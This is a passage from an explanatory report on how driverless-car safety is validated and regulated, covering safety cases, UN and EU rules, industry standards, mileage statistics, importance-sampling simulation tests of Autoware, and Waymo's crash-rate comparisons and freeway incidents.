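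Song and colleagues identified 13 challenges that limit confidence in the evidence. Practitioners don't know when they have covered enough scenarios, and they find some generated scenarios unrealistic. Simulators reproduce reflections, materials and sensor behaviour imperfectly. A network can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on the car's computer, so test results for the original network may not apply to the compressed one. Some failures occur too rarely for engineers to reproduce.

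Practitioners could partly address several of these problems, for example by adding scenarios from road data or repeating simulations after compressing a network. They had no generally effective way to handle irreproducible failures, argue that a learned system is safe, or define "safe enough", and more tests alone will not solve the last two problems.

The researchers recruited seven of the nine practitioners through their contacts, and nobody checked the practitioners' accounts against company records. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these difficulties exist, but not of how common they are in the industry.

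### The safety case as an acceptance criterion

When no single threshold is convincing, developers can combine the evidence in a safety case. Suppose a company claims that its driverless taxi is free from unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for. One supporting claim is that the taxi avoids pedestrians at night, and the evidence is 2,000 simulated encounters without a collision. That evidence depends on a further claim, that the simulated camera is accurate in the dark. If the company has compared the simulator with a real camera only in daylight, the safety case lacks evidence for that claim.

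The main strength of a safety case as an acceptance criterion is that an assessor can reject weak reasoning even when the results are good. Its main weakness is that the manufacturer writes it and chooses the claims, the evidence and often the thresholds. Two competent assessors may also disagree about whether an argument is convincing, which is much less likely with a rule such as "no contact at 40 km/h".

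The UN's new rules rely mainly on the safety case. They consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), a template that countries can adopt into national law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft GTR's "center of gravity". GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) cites a co-chair of the drafting group, who explained that both texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

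### What regulators require

The UN rules and the EU's earlier regulation are similar in structure:

| Rules | Test subject | Evidence required | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | A vehicle with regard to its automated driving system | Audited safety management; safety case; simulation, track and road tests; monitoring after approval | No unreasonable risk, and at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver |
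| GTR 26 | The same, for passenger and goods vehicles | The same, but each country decides who assesses it | The same |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle | Performance tests; documents on safety; safety management; reports from vehicles in use | The performance requirements, and no unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios over the system's lifetime |

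The UN rules apply from Level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority examines the manufacturer's safety case and can check it with its own tests. Under a European Commission proposal posted on GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor may consider the claims in the safety case when choosing scenarios for these tests. The assessor can therefore test the weakest claim, which makes it harder for manufacturers to tune a car to a known list of scenarios. A June 2026 amendment to the GTR requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

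Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to compare an automated car with a "competent and careful human driver", as long as they explain their method, without any method being presumed better than another. The choice can change the result. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s². A human driver who reacts in half a second stops after 19 metres, while one who reacts in three quarters of a second needs 22.5 metres. If the automated car hits the pedestrian, it has done worse than the first driver but may have done no worse than the second.

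UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force, despite the vote in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. GTR 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the underlying agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the GTR, and must give written notice if it finds that it cannot.

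What is tested under Regulation 185 may also change. In October 2026 the United Kingdom presented a paper, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, about approving a driving system as a separate technical unit. This would allow a supplier to obtain approval for a system before a carmaker installs it. It would also raise the question of whether test results from one vehicle apply to another, because the same software may brake later in a heavier vehicle or detect less with differently placed cameras.

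EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers three uses: vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area, vehicles that travel between fixed points, and automated parking. It originally applied only to small production series, according to Wong's *EU Type Approval for Automated Driving Systems*. The European Commission says manufacturers must submit documents because these systems are too complex to assess with performance tests alone. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of a numerical target, but manufacturers may use other measures.

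China issued a mandatory national standard in August 2026. In January, its representative had told the UN working party that the national rules build on the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions. The Chinese standard therefore probably covers the same subject with a similar structure, but a manufacturer's evidence for the UN rules may not be enough in China.

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. A car can meet all of these standards without federal approval of how its software drives. On 31 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened a year-long consultation on guidance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists safety cases, safety management, and verification and validation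 among the possible chapters. Such guidance would describe the evidence the agency considers useful, but it would not set a legal pass rule.

### Standards for a process, an argument or a product

Manufacturers often support their safety cases with industry standards, which differ in what they judge:

| Standard | Test subject | What it mainly judges |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems | The development process, with some limits for hardware |
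| ISO 21448 | A function that works as designed but may still be unsafe | The process, and whether the remaining risk meets criteria that the manufacturer sets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in a vehicle | The process and the safety argument for the component |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4 | The process and the safety argument for the system |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including driverless vehicles | The safety argument |

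ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a short circuit that disables the brakes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be. For the most serious hazards, the standard also sets a target for the product itself of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

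ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian against low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers reduce known hazards by improving the design and search for unknown ones through testing, but they can only estimate how many remain undiscovered.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar reasoning to an AI component and its data, while ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of the complete driving system. The argument for the complete system must justify the limits set for its components. For example, even if a detector meets its limit for missed pedestrians, developers must still explain why that limit is low enough for the car.

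UL 4600 gives assessors long lists of topics that a safety case should address, from sensor faults to maintenance, but it does not set a pass mark for driving. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe both UL 4600 and ISO 21448 as frameworks for coverage analysis, but neither standard prescribes a coverage percentage that every vehicle must reach.

None of the five standards sets a fixed driving test for the finished car, unlike UN Regulation 152, which sets one for emergency braking. A company can follow all of them carefully and still build a car that handles some junctions badly. Compliance is evidence that the company looked for hazards systematically, but the company also needs results from the car itself. ISO/PAS 34506 covers the simulation environment that produces some of those results.

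### Does approval move the uncertainty onto the road?

Eriksson argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) that EU approval never resolves the uncertainty about how an automated car will behave. Under Regulation 2022/1426, authorities limit where the car may drive, test its overall behaviour instead of its inner workings, and continue to monitor it after approval. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

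Regulators argue for monitoring because some faults are too rare to find before deployment. Suppose a fault causes a dangerous manoeuvre once per million kilometres. A road test of 100,000 kilometres has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, while 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day will encounter it about every five days. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes monitoring under the UN rules as a feedback loop through which such discoveries can improve the system. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation's advocacy director similarly describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation.

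Regulators can also point out that new human drivers gain much of their experience on public roads after a short test, although a software fault, unlike a new driver's mistake, can affect every car with the same version. Pedestrians are also exposed to the risk without the choice that passengers have about getting in.

Eriksson is right that approval leaves uncertainty, but that isn't a reason for regulators to drop monitoring, because the rare faults would still be there without it. Instead, the size of the fleet should depend on the evidence. If the fault above takes 30 days to repair, it will occur about six more times in the fleet of 1,000 cars. In a fleet of 20, it would probably not occur again in that time, although the company would need 250 days on average to discover it. Releasing cars in stages, as one of the interviewed companies does, limits the harm from a fault that nobody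 has found yet.

Monitoring also works only if companies report what happens and authorities can act on it. The UN rules require manufacturers to report significant safety events. In the United States, NHTSA requires crash reports for automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. In 2026 it sought to renew that requirement in a streamlined form focused on critical safety information. Shorter reports are less work for companies, but without the software version or the driving conditions, it would be much harder to tell whether two crashes have the same cause.

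## How is a low crash rate shown, and what does it leave out?

A company can drive enough miles on real roads to show that its cars rarely crash, or estimate a crash rate beforehand in simulation. Either way, the rate leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as driving into a closed construction zone.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car crashes at random, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. Its chance of driving *m* miles without a crash is *e<sup>−rm</sup>*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, a fleet has to drive so far without a crash that cars with rate *r* would have had at most a 5% chance of doing the same:

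$$e^{-rm} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same formula, showing a rate below 3 crashes per million miles would take only one million miles without a crash, which the fleet would cover in 17 days.

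These distances apply only if no one dies. With one death, the fleet needs 435 million miles to show the same thing, and with two it needs 578 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes, because earlier calculations used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for such small counts. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars, according to a RAND figure cited by GlobalSpec.

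The calculation also treats each death as a separate random event, although one crash can kill several people. The blog Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, citing 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes. Counting crashes would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list the other assumptions: events are independent, and their expected number grows in proportion to the distance driven. This means neither the car nor its surroundings may change in a way that affects the risk.

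Pooling a fleet's miles to estimate a single death rate assumes that the software stays the same, but companies update it. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks, so each version drives 32 million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the company has shown with 95% confidence only that this version's death rate is below 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate. Discarding all the miles from earlier versions may be too strict, since updates leave most of the software unchanged, but the company would have to justify counting them.

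The test roads also have to be representative of the roads the car will drive on. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles on quiet roads and ten times per million on busy ones. If a tenth of its future miles are on busy roads, its overall rate will be 1.9 crashes per million miles. A company that tests only on quiet roads would measure a rate of 1 per million, about half the overall rate.

Engineers can need less test driving to show a low failure rate if they know how the car works inside. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system. In a simplified example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Adjusted for the small sample, their failure probabilities are 1/1002,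 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the chance that at least two fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

The hundredfold saving depends on the three sensors failing independently. If something like heavy spray blinds all three in one of 10,000 encounters, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal it. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none can fully replace it.

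### Making rare dangers common

Importance sampling reduces the amount of simulated driving needed to estimate a low crash rate. Testers make dangerous events much more frequent than in real traffic, then correct for this by giving each resulting crash a smaller weight.

Suppose another driver runs a red light on one in 10,000 approaches to a junction. The car under test crashes in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. The testers don't know this 20% and want to estimate the crash rate, so they make the other driver run the light on half of all simulated approaches:

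| | Ordinary traffic | Test traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another driver runs the light | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Expected crashes in 1,000 approaches | 0.02 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Estimated crashes per approach | 0.00002 | 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002 |

Both methods give the right answer on average, but in ordinary traffic the testers would need about 50,000 approaches to see a single crash. The general formula, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, is:

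$$P(A) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,P(A \mid x_i)$$

*P(A)* is the crash rate per run, *P(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the probability of run *i* in ordinary traffic, and *q(x<sub>i</sub>)* is its probability in the test traffic. *P(A | x<sub>i</sub>)* is the chance of a crash in run *i*. Testers can replace it with 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not.

The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If real drivers run the light twice as often as assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. The method also works badly when testers make the wrong events more frequent. Suppose the car very occasionally crashes when everyone obeys the lights. Such a crash has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, so a single one in 1,000 runs would make the estimate about 100 times higher.

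### The Mcity assessment

Researchers at the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate for Autoware, an open-source stack that researchers often test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of Autoware's latest version, Autoware.Universe. Both are black-box tests, so an outside organisation could run them on a commercial car.

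The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam, with 14 competencies and 33 to 99 cases for each. For example, each case in which another car cuts in has a set distance and speed difference between the two cars, which the researchers chose using 11,701 cut-ins from real traffic. They rate each case by how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a collision, and count it as high-risk if only 1% of human drivers in the recordings braked that hard. They leave out cases that need no real reaction and cases that demand more than any recorded driver managed.

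The system drives each case three times and has to avoid a collision in every run to pass the competency. Autoware passed six of the 14:

| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a vehicle that cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| Following another vehicle | 40 | 0% |
| Responding to a vehicle that drifts into the lane from alongside | 36 | 0% |
| Responding to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
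| Passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Obeying a traffic light | 40 | 0% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 2.8% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Responding to a vehicle that enters the roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 55.6% |
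| Responding to an oncoming vehicle in its lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |

The result "six of 14" does not show how much the failures differed. Autoware failed the left turn because of seven collisions in 273 runs, but it hit the pedestrian away from a crosswalk in 78 of 99. The chance of passing also depends on the number of cases. A system with a 1% chance of a collision in each run would pass a competency with 40 cases about 30% of the time, but would pass a competency with 99 cases only 5% of the time.

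A system can pass a test without driving well. Autoware overreacted to 81% of the cut-ins, and Liu and colleagues warn that unexpectedly hard or early braking can cause a rear-end collision.

They also attach a confidence level to each pass, assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. For harder cases, they assume this over a smaller range of similar cases. The assumption is reasonable for many systems, but Li and colleagues found that some driving systems fail easier tests after passing harder ones.

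### One crash every 330 miles

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the system drives laps of a simulated town with junctions, roundabouts and ordinary traffic. To produce realistic crashes, the researchers made each simulated driver occasionally ignore one of the six nearest vehicles for a short time. They adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data.

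The test then makes dangerous situations more frequent. At each moment, the software looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the system under test, based on how often a human driver would make each manoeuvre and how dangerous it would be. It makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely and leaves the other vehicles unchanged. The weights correct the crash rate for this change.

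After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers also found faults they had not been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also kept going when it had the right of way, even if another driver was clearly not going to stop, and it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light.

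### How much depends on the simulation?

The estimate leaves out Autoware's perception. Liu and colleagues gave the stack the true positions of all road users, so none of these crashes came from a missed pedestrian. With real sensors, the crash rate could well be higher.

Other features of the simulation could make the rate too high. Real drivers may give a hesitant driverless car more room than the simulated drivers do. The human rate may leave out unreported minor crashes, while a simulator records every contact. If half of all human crashes are missing, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 500. The close match between simulated and real human crash rates is only modest reassurance, because the researchers tuned the simulated errors to crash statistics.

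Only very large errors would reverse the conclusion that this version of Autoware crashes far more often than people do in such traffic. A simple way to check the weighting would be to simulate 10,000 miles of ordinary traffic without it, which should produce about 30 crashes if the rate is 3 per 1,000 miles. This would not test whether the simulated drivers are realistic, and for a system as safe as a human driver, it would take millions of miles.

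Liu and colleagues also tested two real cars on the Mcity track. One, a Lincoln running Autoware, drove among virtual vehicles and again received their true positions. It crashed in similar ways to the simulated car, for example when a virtual driver ran a red light. This result supports the simulation of the car's own motion, but it does not test how realistic the virtual traffic is, because that traffic came from the same model as before.

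The other car was a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software. It used its own sensors and faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk. It passed all ten cases, five of each, at a normal driving speed of 20 mph. Autoware had done badly in both situations in simulation, but the two can't be compared fairly because the Tesla drove so few cases. If the five cases of each kind were equally difficult, passing all five would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% for that kind. Liu and colleagues present these runs as showing that the test works on a commercial car.

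### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo has enough driverless miles to compare real crash rates. The company had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Waymo publishes its crash counts for five areas alongside an estimate for human drivers there:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
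| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The injury result is precise because it is based on about 180 crashes, compared with over 1,000 predicted by the benchmark. If the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. The interval for serious injuries is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because that result is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 predicted.

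The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. These include crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo car from behind.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and unchanged software. Waymo's total combines many software versions. The company argues that researchers also combined versions when they studied emergency braking, and that dividing the miles by version would make the results less certain. It also says that the comparison does not establish whether a new version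 is safe enough, which it decides based on its safety case.

### Who is the human driver in the comparison?

Waymo's percentage reduction in injuries depends as much on the human benchmark as on its own record. Its injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rate is higher in Los Angeles, but the lower benchmark there accounts for most of the difference between the two reductions.

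Waymo calculates the benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Some districts have more crashes than others, so it weights each one by the miles its own cars drive there. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the injury benchmark accordingly. If the correction divides the reported rate by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The reduction for airbag crashes is also 82% without such a correction, so the correction cannot explain most of the difference between Waymo's crash rate and the benchmark.

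The company's crash rate and the human benchmark also have to use the same units. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed cars, or one per 100 miles. A company counts a crash for each of its own cars, so the benchmark has to count crashed cars too. In this example, counting crashes instead would make a driverless car that crashes as often as a human driver appear to crash twice as often.

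Critics often say that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its headline. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing today's traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive in each city.

Excluding impaired drivers from the human benchmark would probably not change Waymo's result much. If impaired drivers had 30% of the injury crashes in 5% of the miles, the benchmark for everyone else would be 3.77 × 0.70/0.95 = 2.78, and Waymo's rate would still be 76% lower. A stricter benchmark could change the conclusion for another company whose cars are only slightly better than the average driver.

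Another objection is that a driverless car often travels empty, so it has fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that its injury count includes people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good reply because airbag deployments fell about as much as injuries did.

### An outside study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. They had to deal with different definitions of a crash. During the study period, driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The difference is visible in Waymo's data, where no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of the reported single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle collisions.

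The researchers read the description of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged 22% reportable. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of the reportable crashes involved Waymo cars without a human driver, in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

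The 68% reduction is not very sensitive to these judgements. If the researchers had counted 96 crashes instead of 64, Waymo's rate would still have been 53% lower. Their standard may even understate the reduction, because people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

The results by city are less consistent. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. Across all four cities, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

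This is good evidence that Waymo's lower crash rate is real, although the study is not fully independent because it uses the company's mileage and crash reports. It provides little evidence about other operators. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes and Zoox had ten, but neither company published the miles needed to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. The reporting rules also change, as they did in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so a fall in reports does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

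### Dangerous driving without a crash

In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. A car that ignores the lights without crashing does not raise the crash rate. A traffic-law oracle, which checks whether a car obeys traffic law, would have detected the violation if the tests had included a stopped school bus.

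On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that cars had repeatedly driven into work zones and that one tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back all traffic. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted.

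California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November. The restriction covers both passenger service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five US areas where its cars had driven on them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

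The low crash rate is consistent with the restriction, because Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets. The company had too few freeway miles for a separate result. Even a freeway crash rate would have left out these incidents if nobody was hit.

A simple oracle for closures would fail the run if the car crosses the line of cones. For the traffic break, the oracle would fail the run if the car does not stay behind the police vehicle. Testers also need a coverage criterion that requires tests of closures with different layouts, at different speeds, by day and night. None of the 14 Mcity competencies includes a school bus, a construction closure or a police officer directing traffic, so a car could pass them all and still make these mistakes. We cannot tell from the incidents alone whether Waymo had tested such situations beforehand.

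Human drivers also enter closures and pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's cars may do so less often. To find out, regulators would need to know how many closures and stopped buses the cars handled correctly, and have similar figures for human drivers. But regulators have good reason to act before they know the rate, because every car with the same software may repeat the mistake.

Three entries without a collision are also very weak evidence that entering a closure is harmless. Suppose a fleet enters one closure per million freeway miles, and one entry in 100 seriously injures a worker. That adds 0.01 serious crashes per million freeway miles, the same as the current rate for Waymo's cars from all causes on ordinary streets. On average, the fleet would drive about 100 million freeway miles before the first such injury appeared in its crash record.

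Crash counts can also miss harm that follows a collision. Liu and colleagues recall that in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet. In a crash rate, the event would count as one injury crash whether the car had stopped immediately or driven on. A simulation that ends at first contact would also miss the dragging, so testers have to keep it running and check what the car does next. Cruise cars also blocked intersections and severely disrupted traffic, which a crash rate leaves out unless a collision results. Testers can measure how long a car obstructs other traffic, especially emergency vehicles.
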